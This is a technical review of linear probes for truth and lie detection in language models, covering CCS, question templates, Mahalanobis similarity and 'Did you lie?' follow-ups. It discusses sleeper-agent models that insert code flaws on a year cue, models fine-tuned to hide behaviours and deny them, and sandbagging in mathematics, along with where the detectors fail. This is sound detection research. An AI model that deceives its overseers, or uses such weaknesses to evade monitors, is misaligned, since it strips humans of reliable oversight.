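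Schouten and Bloem's own alternative ranks many directions at once. Each normalized pair has a shared part, which is the average of its two activations, and a contrasting part, which is half their difference. Their method scores a direction by

variance of the contrasting part − variance of the shared part

and finds the best direction, then the best one at right angles to it, and so on. This is an *eigenproblem*, a standard calculation with no random start. The scores, or *eigenvalues*, show whether one direction stands out. PCA on the differences uses only the contrasting part. Subtracting the shared part helped at the period token, where the new method scored between 93% and 99% on the three datasets on which the top principal component had failed.

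The method can reveal distractors, though it does not remove them. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest on Amazon reviews, while two stood out on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. CCS did little better than chance on COPA. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that the top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

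COPA thus contains an equivalent of "Banana" and "Shed" that no one added on purpose. One of the two choices is often more unpleasant than the other, so changing the answer from 1 to 2 also changes the sentiment of the chosen event. Normalizing each half does not remove this difference. A researcher without labels would have seen two strong directions and still needed to work out which one, if either, represented truth.

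The same method gives direct evidence for the terms in the derivation. Schouten and Bloem applied it to statements that placed cities in correct or incorrect countries, with and without "not". They found three directions in Llama-2-7B at right angles to one another. One separated true statements from false ones, another reflected whether the statement would be true without "not", and the third reflected whether "not" was present. These are the terms in *at*, *t* and *a* respectively, where *a* stands for the negation and *t* for the truth of the unnegated statement.

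### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies CCS to harmful and harmless claims in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In one dataset, the two claims in a pair differ by a negation, as in a statement that a group of people "are inferior" and one that they "are not inferior". Each claim is followed by "Yes" in one input and "No" in another, which gives four inputs per pair.

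They first measured how often the CCS score separated the harmful claims from the harmless ones. They then introduced two further measures of whether the four outputs fit together. The simpler one, the *contradiction index*, is

p(harmless, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(harmless, No) × p(harmful, No)

One measure is 0 when the probe fully accepts one claim and fully rejects the other, 0.5 when all four outputs are 0.5, and 2 when the probe gives all four inputs a probability of 1. The other measure, *polar consistency*, compares the probe's acceptance of the harmless claim with its rejection of the harmful one. It is close to zero both when the two match perfectly and when the probe has no preference at all, so it is not very informative without the other scores.

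As a rough matched-filler control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "are ttt inferior". Scores worsened in the models that had seemed to separate harmful from harmless claims well, but not in models that separated them less clearly. The researchers take this as a sign that their measures distinguish real representations from artifacts.

Given the drop, something about "not" itself must have mattered. If the probes in the better models had only detected that one sentence contained an extra item, "ttt" should have worked just as well.

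This does not show that the models combined "not" with the rest of the sentence to work out its meaning. Wherever the harmless claim is the one with "not", as in this example, the word appears exactly when the claim is harmless. In the derivation, *b* then equals *t* and the pair difference becomes 2t(C + D), so no analysis of these pairs alone can separate the directions C and D. A probe could score well by detecting how the word "not" combines with "Yes" and "No", and its score would also fall when "ttt" replaced "not". The answers are also ambiguous here, because "No" after "they are not inferior" can mean either that the claim is wrong or that they are indeed not inferior.

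Like other fillers, "ttt" is not neutral. It makes the sentence odd, and a tokenizer may split it into a different number of tokens than "not", so the scores could have fallen for reasons other than the missing negation.

The results are even harder to interpret for the models whose scores did not fall. A probe that is already close to chance has little room to get worse, whatever it responds to. An unchanged score would be informative only if it had started high, because that would show that the separation did not need a negation.

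Two changes to the items would make the test stronger. One is to replace "not" with an ordinary word such as "still", which would keep the sentence natural and the claim harmful. The other is to add pairs in which "not" makes the claim harmful, such as "are equal" and "are not equal", so that "not" no longer always marks the harmless claim. If a probe trained on the original pairs still ranked the harmless claims higher in the new pairs, it could not be relying on "not" alone.

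## Asking the model whether a statement is true

CCS adds an answer to a statement. A researcher can instead put a question before the statement and let the model answer. Truth probes commonly use statements with neither addition. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple statements and reported that the probes also worked on logical variations and on question answering. If a model had one direction for truth, asking whether a statement is true should change that direction little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared probes for plain statements with probes for the same statements inside a question, and ran several controls to find which part of the added text mattered.

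### The same statements with and without a question

The study covers Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion, all four trained to follow instructions. The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Each of the nine tasks is a set of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true.

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | one fact, one negated fact, two facts joined by "and" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
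| Counting | lists of two, five or six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Arithmetic | one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |

In the plain template, the model receives only the statement. The main question template is "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:", with a line break after the question. In three other templates, the question is whether the statement is true or false, whether the model can evaluate the statement's truthfulness, or whether the model can evaluate an arithmetic expression. All four question templates end with "Answer:".

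The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every task, template and layer, using activations at the last token. They first subtracted the mean activation and gave the probe no constant term, so each probe is just a direction. Subtracting the mean also removes the template's marker effect, so a uniform shift cannot explain any difference between the directions.

The last token is the statement's period in the plain template but the colon after "Answer" in the question templates, so the added text changes where a last-token probe reads. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize last-token probing in general, because a model need not carry information about truth all the way to the end of the text.

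### Different directions, uneven transfer

The plain and questioned probes mostly had low cosine similarity. They were almost at right angles for the retrieval tasks, but similarity was higher in the last layers for counting and arithmetic. The probes for the four question templates were highly similar to one another despite the different wording.

The low similarity in early layers may have little to do with truth. The plain probe for single facts was almost perfect on its own task from layer 4 onward, but its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it ranked false negated statements above true ones. A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would do the same. By the middle layers, the probe also worked on negated facts, so comparisons there are more informative.

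Poulis and colleagues also applied the plain probes, without retraining, to activations from the main question template. The arithmetic probes got worse but did not collapse. Their largest drop was for one-step arithmetic at layer 12, where the AUROC on plain statements was already only about 0.65. The AUROC of the probes for single and negated facts fell sharply at some layers, and the counting probes did much worse throughout. Shifting all the activations equally would not change AUROC, so these losses must come from an interaction between the template and the statements.

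A third test kept the template fixed and changed the task. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUROC on the retrieval tasks of 0.96 with plain statements and 1.0 with an added question about whether the statement was true. The gain was larger for a probe trained on two-step arithmetic, which transferred only weakly with plain statements but reached 0.96 with the question.

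Adding a question did not make truth easier to detect in general. In some tasks, the probe detected truth only at a later layer, or its best score fell. With the main question, the probe for three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 on its own task, and its transfer to facts did not improve, although it did with other questions. The question about arithmetic expressions helped transfer less than the general questions did. Probes still transferred poorly to counting in longer lists with every template. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting to retrieval, so the pattern in Llama may not hold for other models.

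### Four controls

Each control changes part of the main question template.

| Template | Similarity to plain directions | Arithmetic-to-fact transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Question + statement + "Answer:" | low | better than plain |
| Question + statement + "Answer." | low, almost the same as with a colon | not reported |
| Question + statement | high | not reported |
| "Green table running bright." + statement + "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than with a question | similar to plain |
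| "Read the following sentence." + statement + "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than with a question | similar to plain |

Replacing the colon with a period makes the last token the same as in the plain template. The directions barely changed, so the identity of the last token cannot explain the low similarity. The read position still differs, however, because the new period comes after "Answer", while the plain probe reads the period that ends the statement.

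The next control removes "Answer:", so the template ends with the statement's own period. This time the directions were highly similar to the plain ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the question alone does not produce the shift.

Because of the causal mask, adding "Answer:" after the statement doesn't change the statement's activations, provided the tokenizer splits the statement in the same way. Dropping "Answer:" is therefore equivalent to running the full template and reading the activations at the end of the statement. In a single run, a probe's direction would be close to the plain one at the statement's period but very different a couple of tokens later.

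The last two controls are matched fillers. "Green table running bright." is meaningless, and "Read the following sentence." is an instruction that doesn't mention truth. Both moved the directions away from the plain ones, but less than a question did, and neither changed the pattern of transfer between tasks.

### What belongs to the question and what to "Answer:"

Together, the controls suggest that part of the shift in direction is due to "Answer:" rather than the question. The question alone left the directions close to the plain ones, while the fillers, which contain no question about truth but end with the same suffix as the question template, moved them substantially. The suffix would also help explain the high similarity among the four question templates, which all end with "Answer:".

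This is an inference, because Poulis and colleagues did not test a plain statement followed only by "Answer:". If that template moved the directions as far as the fillers did, the suffix would be enough to cause that part of the shift. If its directions stayed close to the plain ones, the suffix would have an effect only after some other text, however meaningless. The study also compares the fillers only with the plain template. If the filler directions were very similar to the question directions, that would mean the suffix accounts for most of the shift.

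Transfer seems to improve only when the prompt includes the question. With fillers of the same length and suffix, transfer looked much like it did with plain statements. It is unclear whether the question would be enough without "Answer:", because the researchers compared only the directions for the template that omits it.

Transfer may also improve because the question makes the model prepare a reply, even if its representation of truth becomes no more general. After "Answer:", the model is preparing a reply, and the right reply to a correct statement is "Yes" or "True" whether the statement is about cities or sums. An arithmetic probe could therefore transfer well by detecting that the model is about to agree. The fillers don't set up such a reply, which would explain why they did not help. The directions were similar whether the template's answer options were "Yes" and "No" or "TRUE" and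 "FALSE", so the probe can't depend on one particular word, but it could still depend on agreement in general.

The study did not examine the models' answers. One test would be to tell the model to answer "No" to correct statements about cities, then apply a probe trained on arithmetic with the usual answers. If the probe ranked false statements above true ones, it would be tracking the reply rather than the statement's truth.

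### Why different probes can read the same representation

A probe's weights give a direction that separates two groups of activations, which is not always the direction in which the groups differ. The low cosine similarity is therefore not enough to conclude that the model represents truth differently after a question.

Suppose that *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and that *n* is an irrelevant quantity that varies between statements, such as how common the city's name is. Let the activations be

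plain: (t + n, n/3, 0)

with a question: (t + n, 0, n/3)

Truth affects both activations in the same way, through the first entry. To recover *t* from the plain activation, a probe has to cancel *n*, and the weights (1, −3, 0) do this. With a question, the right weights are (1, 0, −3). The two probes have a cosine similarity of 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles, although adding the question moves only the noise.

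A probe can also transfer poorly for the same reason. The plain probe gives *t* + *n* instead of *t* when applied to the activation with a question. If *n* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the probe's AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.68. Poor transfer shows that something in the activations has changed, but not that the representation of truth has changed.

Real probes have weights of this kind. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning would make the model answer correctly. They used each probe's weights and the covariance of the data to calculate the direction in which the two groups of activations differed. This direction had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with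 the difference between the groups' means, but only 0.30 with the probe's weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The weights also depended more on the training data. Each probe had five versions, trained on overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar versions had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences.

A model can also carry the same information in several directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on several kinds of true and false statements, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each separated true from false statements of all these kinds with high accuracy. Two probes can therefore have a cosine similarity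 of 0 and both detect truth. The researchers call it "flawed" to treat dissimilar probes as evidence against a shared representation of truth.

### Weighting the comparison by the data

Ordinary cosine similarity counts every entry of the weight vectors equally, even those where the activations hardly vary. Suppose the activations have two entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores are almost identical because the second entry barely contributes. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ying and colleagues studied, the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes' weights can differ in many directions with little effect on their scores.

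*Mahalanobis cosine similarity* corrects for this. For two probes with weights *u* and *v*, it is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. In the example above it is 0.998.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well each kind of similarity predicts transfer. They measured the similarity between a probe from one dataset and a probe trained on the target dataset, then fitted a straight line to predict the first probe's AUROC on the target from that similarity. The table shows R², the share of the variation in AUROC that the line explains.

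| Model and data | Weighted by covariance | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |

The second row is for a model of the same family and size as the one Poulis and colleagues used in their main experiments. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only about half of the variation there.

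The weighted measure needs labelled examples from the target dataset, and the straight-line relationship weakens if true and false examples are unbalanced or hard to separate. For mean-difference directions, R² fell to 0.79. The weighted measure also shows only whether one probe can replace another, not whether the underlying representation is the same. In the example with the moving noise, the two probes have a weighted similarity of only 0.32 on the activations with a question, even though truth affects both sets of activations identically.

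### Retrained and frozen probes

When researchers train a new probe for each template, they change the probe along with the input. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and told it to reveal the bit to allies and lie about it to rivals. He trained probes for the bit on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, using 14 variants of the instructions.

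A single probe, trained with a fifteenth wording and then frozen, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on every variant. When a new probe was trained for each variant, AUROC on the same activations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the low scores would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies. In conversations with allies, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so the training data do not determine whether a probe will follow the truth or the answer.

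Poulis and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using frozen probes to test transfer from plain to questioned statements, and this test also shows large losses. Retraining alone can't explain the low similarity between the question templates and plain statements either, because the probes for the different question templates were also trained separately, yet the templates are highly similar to one another. So the activations at the read position differ in a way that affects the probes. It is less clear whether the difference lies in how the model represents truth or in the other information at that position.

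Comparing mean differences would help, because they do not have to cancel noise. The comparison also needs a baseline for how similar two directions from the same template are. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) provides one for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in wording that suggested either a test or ordinary use, and took the difference in mean activations between the two. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of wordings, the similarity was 0.3749, far lower than the choice of tasks could explain. These values may not apply to truth, because Noël's wordings create the contrast that the direction measures, whereas a question about truth is the same for true and false statements.

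Another option is to train one probe on plain and questioned statements together. If it worked well on both, at least one direction would separate true statements from false ones in both templates. That would not prove that the model uses a single representation, because the probe could be the sum of two directions that each work in one template.

### The statement's own tokens

The question without "Answer:" left the truth direction at the end of the statement almost unchanged. A study of other tasks suggests this may be a general pattern. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compared activations at the tokens of the text being evaluated, which they call *sample tokens*, with activations at the tokens of the model's answer.

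The researchers used five tasks with yes-or-no answers, including whether a sentence is grammatical, whether it contains a stereotype and whether it fits common knowledge about the world. The main experiments covered Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The instruction came before the text in one version of the prompt and after it in another, and a third replaced it with four solved examples. For each version, they trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment from the average activation over the sample tokens or over the answer tokens.

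Probe accuracy varied across the three versions by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction at the sample tokens and 2.2 at the answer tokens. The version with the instruction after the text is a marker-free control for the sample tokens.

An unrelated instruction, which asked whether a sentence contained the letter "a" a specific number of times, had a larger effect. It reduced accuracy in predicting the original judgment by 10 points at the answer tokens but only 2 at the sample tokens. Accuracy at the answer tokens also had a rank correlation of 0.62 with how well the models answered, compared with −0.15 for the sample tokens. Part of that correlation is expected, since the activations at an answer reflect what the model is saying.

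The researchers also blocked attention to the instruction inside the models. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Blocked for | Correct answers | Probe, sample tokens | Probe, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample tokens only | −4.0 | −0.8 | varied by task |
| All later tokens | −58.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

Blocking the sample tokens from attending to the instruction only slightly reduced the information they held about the judgment. At the answer tokens, the block had its largest effect on the grammar task, where probe accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points depending on the layer. The 58-point drop is harder to interpret because the instruction also limited replies to "yes" or "no". Without the instruction, the model may have reached the answer but written it in the wrong form, as the researchers acknowledge.

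Waldis and colleagues also tried reversed answers, with "no" for a positive judgment and "yes" for a negative one. The models' accuracy then fell by up to 20.9 points, while probe accuracy changed little. This doesn't settle whether probes after "Answer:" detect truth or the model's upcoming answer. Settling this would require training a probe with the usual answers and applying it, without retraining, to the reversed ones.

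A probe's accuracy can stay the same even when the relevant direction changes. If an instruction turned that direction by 90 degrees at every sample token, a newly trained probe could score just as well as before. For truth, the template with a question but no "Answer:" left the direction at the statement's last token close to the plain one. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents a statement, rather than how it prepares to reply, therefore has reason to read the activation before the suffix begins.

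## Follow-up questions in lie detection

Researchers who build lie detectors often add a suffix after the model's answer, such as the question "Did you lie?", and read the activation at the "yes" or "no" that follows. This lets them read every response at the same kind of position, whatever its length or topic. The question may also make the model gather its representations of its own honesty at that position. Either the model writes the "yes" or "no" itself, or the researcher *prefills* it, meaning they write it in the model's place.

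### A direction from two short texts

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) applied an early relative of this method to models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to tell from the prompt's activations, before the model wrote anything, whether it would misbehave.

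Researchers built a direction from two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one continuing with "no" and the other with "yes". They took the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then scored ordinary prompts by how far the last-token activation lay along this direction. The AUROC was 0.993. Questions unrelated to code scored low even when the year was 2024, so the direction did not simply detect the year.

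The test prompts contained no added question. The wording could therefore affect which direction the researchers used, but not the activations they measured.

Subtracting one text from the other removes only what the two share, which leaves open whether the direction reflects the word "no" or the fact that "no" is the wrong answer. In the notation of the CCS derivation, A is the effect of the word and C is the effect of the answer being right. For "Are you a helpful AI?", "yes" is right, so *t* is +1 and

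no − yes = −2A − 2C

Another of the questions was "Are you doing something dangerous?" Here "yes" is the worrying answer, so the researchers subtracted in the opposite order. With *t* = −1,

yes − no = 2A − 2C

The word's effect has opposite signs in the two directions, while the effect of correctness has the same sign in both. If the word produced the result, one direction would rank the prompts correctly and the other would rank them backwards. Both directions separated the prompts almost perfectly, so the detector must depend on how the answer combines with the question. CCS's normalization could not have removed the word's effect here, because the mean activation of a single text is that text's own activation.

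### Swapping the question

The researchers also built directions from other questions and from no question at all.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with a similar meaning | above 99% |
| Unrelated questions with a clear right answer | up to 98.7% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | much worse in general |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

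The topic of the question made little difference, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. Some ambiguous questions also gave a useful direction, but a few of these directions worked better with the sign reversed, and a researcher could not know which sign to use without labelled examples of misbehaviour.

Random directions performed poorly on average, and finding the best one requires labels, so its score of 95.3% is not fairly comparable with that of a question chosen in advance. But it does show that the prompts were easy to separate. In some middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would trigger the misbehaviour. A direction that matched this difference only loosely could still separate the prompts well, so the question's high score is weak evidence that it captured anything as specific as deception. Anthropic's researchers suggest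 that the way they trained the models may have made the difference so prominent.

The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the special training, so the cue and the coding topic don't move activations along this direction in every model. This result cannot show what the direction represents in the trained models, because the ordinary model had no hidden behaviour to detect.

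### Training a probe on "Did you lie?"

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put the follow-up question in both the training and test texts. They asked models which country a famous city is in, under three kinds of instruction. Each model then wrote its own reply to the follow-up question, and they trained a probe to detect lies from the activation at that reply.

| Instruction | Answer about the city | Reply to "Did you lie?" | Label |
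|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | true | no | honest |
| Lie, then confess | false | yes | lie |
| Lie, then double down | false | no | lie |

The last row keeps the task from being trivial. The researchers discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed, so "yes" occurs only after lies. A probe that detected only that word would catch every lie the model confessed to but miss those it denied, so it must use other information to catch them all.

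Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Chance is 0.5. In their main test, half of the prompts that induced lies also told the model to stick to its story. If a model obeyed that instruction and confessed to all its other lies, a detector that only looked for "yes" would score 0.75, a more demanding baseline than chance.

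Jayabahu's game with a secret bit shows how much it can matter whether a probe's training data includes lies. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for lying to rivals. A truth probe trained only on the model's conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on its conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The mixed training set was also about twice as large. In addition, the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the input.

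### Rewording the question

Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for three wordings and tested them on models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The table gives median balanced accuracy and the scores for three of the models.

| Question | Median | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen 3.5 4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you lie in the last message? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Were you being honest with that response? | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
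| Was the answer you just gave truthful? | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The medians differ by only 0.03, but the wording changed DeepSeek's score by 0.14, and the best wording varied by model. A researcher who tries only one wording on one model could easily mistake the wording's effect for a property of the model.

Each wording had its own probe, so the results show that the method works across wordings, but not that a single probe would. A liar who denies lying says "no" to the first question in the table but "yes" to the other two, so a probe trained on one question could fail on another if it relied partly on the answer word. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each probe so that each one flagged 1% of ordinary responses. Some of the differences between wordings may therefore come from the threshold rather than from how well the probes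 rank lies above honest answers.

Follow-up questions can help detect lies without mentioning lying. Cooney and colleagues also tested a method that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each response. A classifier that used the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 across 20 models, and one that used the activations at the replies scored 0.76. Lying therefore affects how models reply to questions on other subjects. These results are only roughly comparable with those from a single direct question, because 50 replies provide much more data than one.

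### Models trained to lie

In the tests so far, a prompt told or pushed the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to hide a behaviour without being prompted to. One kind of model assumes that the user is a woman and tailors its advice accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning states what it is hiding, which gives the researchers evidence that the denial is a lie.

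The next table compares the "Did you lie?" probe with the unrelated questions and with a probe that uses no question and averages its score over the response. Each entry gives the median for prompted lies, then the median for the models trained to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Response probe, no question | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
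| 50 unrelated questions, reply probabilities | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe held up best on the new models in balanced accuracy, but it did no better in AUROC than the probe without a question. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from its threshold still working on those models, rather than from being better at ranking lies above honest answers.

To find out whether the training or the hidden behaviour caused the drop, the researchers gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt that described the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the behaviour alone does not make the probe fail. The researchers attribute the drop to fine-tuning.

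Another possible reason is that the probe partly detected the instruction to lie. Every lie in its training data followed such an instruction, and the system prompt for the gender secret also told the model to deny what it knew. If so, the probe would do well on the prompted version and poorly on the fine-tuned models, which had no such instruction in their input.

### With and without the question

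*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a marker-free control for a similar method. Its detector scored responses either on their own or after an added exchange in which the user asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and the reply is always a prefilled "Yes". Because the reply never varies, it cannot reveal whether the model would have confessed.

When the detector's training data and the test responses came from the same distribution, the follow-up exchange barely changed AUROC in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On other datasets, Llama's AUROC stayed the same on one, rose slightly on another and rose sharply on a third, while Qwen's fell by a small to moderate amount. A follow-up question can therefore help a probe transfer to new kinds of responses, but it does not always do so.

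### Which response tokens to average

Without a follow-up question, a researcher has to decide which of the response's own tokens to read. In September 2026, one researcher tested how much this choice matters in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researcher trained deception probes on 287 role-playing dialogues and evaluated them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some honest and some deliberately wrong.

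One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over the last four tokens. Each probe scored the original answers and then versions of them rewritten in a fixed template, "After considering the question, my answer is ...", which kept the chosen option but dropped the reasoning.

| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
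| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewording raised AUROC with one token average and lowered it with the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. On the original answers, the probe ranked deceptive answers mostly below honest ones with one choice of tokens and slightly above them with the other. A later correction to the setup of the training responses barely changed the pattern.

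These figures may have little to do with deception. The labels were so closely tied to the source of the questions that a score based only on the source dataset had an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that responded to differences between the datasets could therefore have an AUROC well above or below 0.5. The template also removed the reasoning that had led to the labels. Each way of averaging had its own probe, so the comparison changes both the probe and the tokens. A follow-up question with a prefilled reply avoids having to choose response tokens, since a probe can read the same word after every response.

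### Subtracting the score for "No" from the score for "Yes"

A prefilled reply also allows a researcher to score the same response twice. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model once with "Yes." and once with "No." as the reply. The probe estimates how likely the reply is to be a lie. Their *contrast score* for this question is

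contrast = probe score after "Yes." − probe score after "No."

The contrast should be low after an honest response, when "Yes." is true and "No." is false, and high after a dishonest one. For questions such as "Did you lie?", where "No." is the dishonest reply, the order of the subtraction is reversed.

With a linear probe, the effects of the response's topic and length cancel in each contrast, as they do in the pair differences of CCS. The reply's own effect shifts all the contrasts equally, so the contrasts differ only through the interaction between the reply and the response. That interaction can still be irrelevant, as with "Banana" and "Shed".

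The cancellation is exact only for raw probe scores, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes convert each score into a probability before subtracting. For example, the replies might change the raw score by +1 after one response and −1 after another, while the topic of one response adds 3 to both of its scores.

| Raw scores | Difference | Probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.462 |
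| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.982 and 0.881 | 0.101 |

The topic cancels out of the difference in raw scores but shrinks the difference in probabilities by more than three quarters, so converting the scores to probabilities reintroduces some of the content effect.

The researchers also compared their best-performing kind of probe with a simple form of self-rating, the model's preference for "No" over "Yes" at the same position. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, both had a median AUROC of 0.91. In that test, the probe got little information from the activations beyond what was already in the model's next-word probabilities.

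### When adding a question deletes earlier text

In a left-to-right model, adding a suffix normally doesn't change earlier activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a case where adding a follow-up question does change them, because adding the question also changes the earlier text.

A researcher usually gives a chat model a list of messages. A program called a *chat template* turns the list into a single text, adding special tokens that show who wrote what. For a reasoning model, the text of an answer has two parts, the reasoning and then the visible reply. When a new user message follows, some chat templates drop the reasoning from earlier answers:

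- Without a follow-up, the model receives the user's question, its own reasoning and its visible reply.
- With a follow-up, the template for Qwen 3.5 produces the user's question, the visible reply, the follow-up question and "Yes."

The template for Nemotron-3, a family of Nvidia models, also drops the reasoning by default but has an option to keep it. The template for Kimi K3 always keeps it.

The causal mask still prevents the follow-up from affecting earlier tokens, but the new input also omits the reasoning. The visible reply now comes right after the user's question, so its tokens have new positions and can no longer attend to the reasoning. The model recomputes their activations, so even a probe that read only the visible reply would get different results.

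Hollinsworth and colleagues used the Qwen 3.6 27B versions of seven kinds of hidden-behaviour model from Cooney and colleagues. The table shows how well their probe separated false denials from honest ones. The first column averages the probe's scores for the individual models.

| Hidden behaviour | Reasoning deleted, question added | Reasoning kept, no question |
|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours such as inventing citations | 0.92 | 0.91 |
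| Knowing the user's gender (two models) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Underperforming in mathematics | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Median of all seven | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The largest gap is for the gender secret. The user's gender appears explicitly in these models' reasoning, so a probe that can use this text has an easier task. But the two columns differ in both the question and whether the reasoning is present, so the table can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

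A separate test compared results with and without the model's reasoning, changing nothing else. The researchers put a hint in multiple-choice questions that sometimes led the model to abandon its own answer, and then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. Keeping the reasoning raised AUROC for every probe on Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, although the gain on Kimi K3 was negligible for two of the four kinds of probe. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of the deceptive cases but in only 60% to 74% of the honest ones, so part of the gain may have come from the probes detecting that mention.

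Keeping the reasoning does not always help. On another of the paper's tasks, it lowered AUROC in the smallest Nemotron-3 model by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. In the largest model, it changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

Deletion may also affect how to interpret the drop that Cooney and colleagues found. If they used the default template for Qwen 3.5, adding "Did you lie?" removed the reasoning, which was the only text that contained a fine-tuned model's secret. In the prompted version, the secret was still in the system prompt. This difference alone could make the prompted lies easier to detect.

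Researchers can avoid the problem by adding the follow-up directly to the existing tokens instead of passing it through the template as a new message. To separate the effect of deleting the reasoning from the effect of asking the question, they would need four runs, one for each combination of reasoning kept or deleted and question present or absent. They can check the inputs by printing them in full with and without the follow-up and confirming that everything before it is identical.

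### Properties that coincide with lying

Even with a fixed input and read position, a probe may have learned something that merely coincides with lying in its training data. For example, the answer "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is false, but it is also unlikely and contrary to the model's training, so a direction from this pair could reflect any of these three properties.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes, including the one from this pair and the "Did you lie?" probe, on data that separate such properties:

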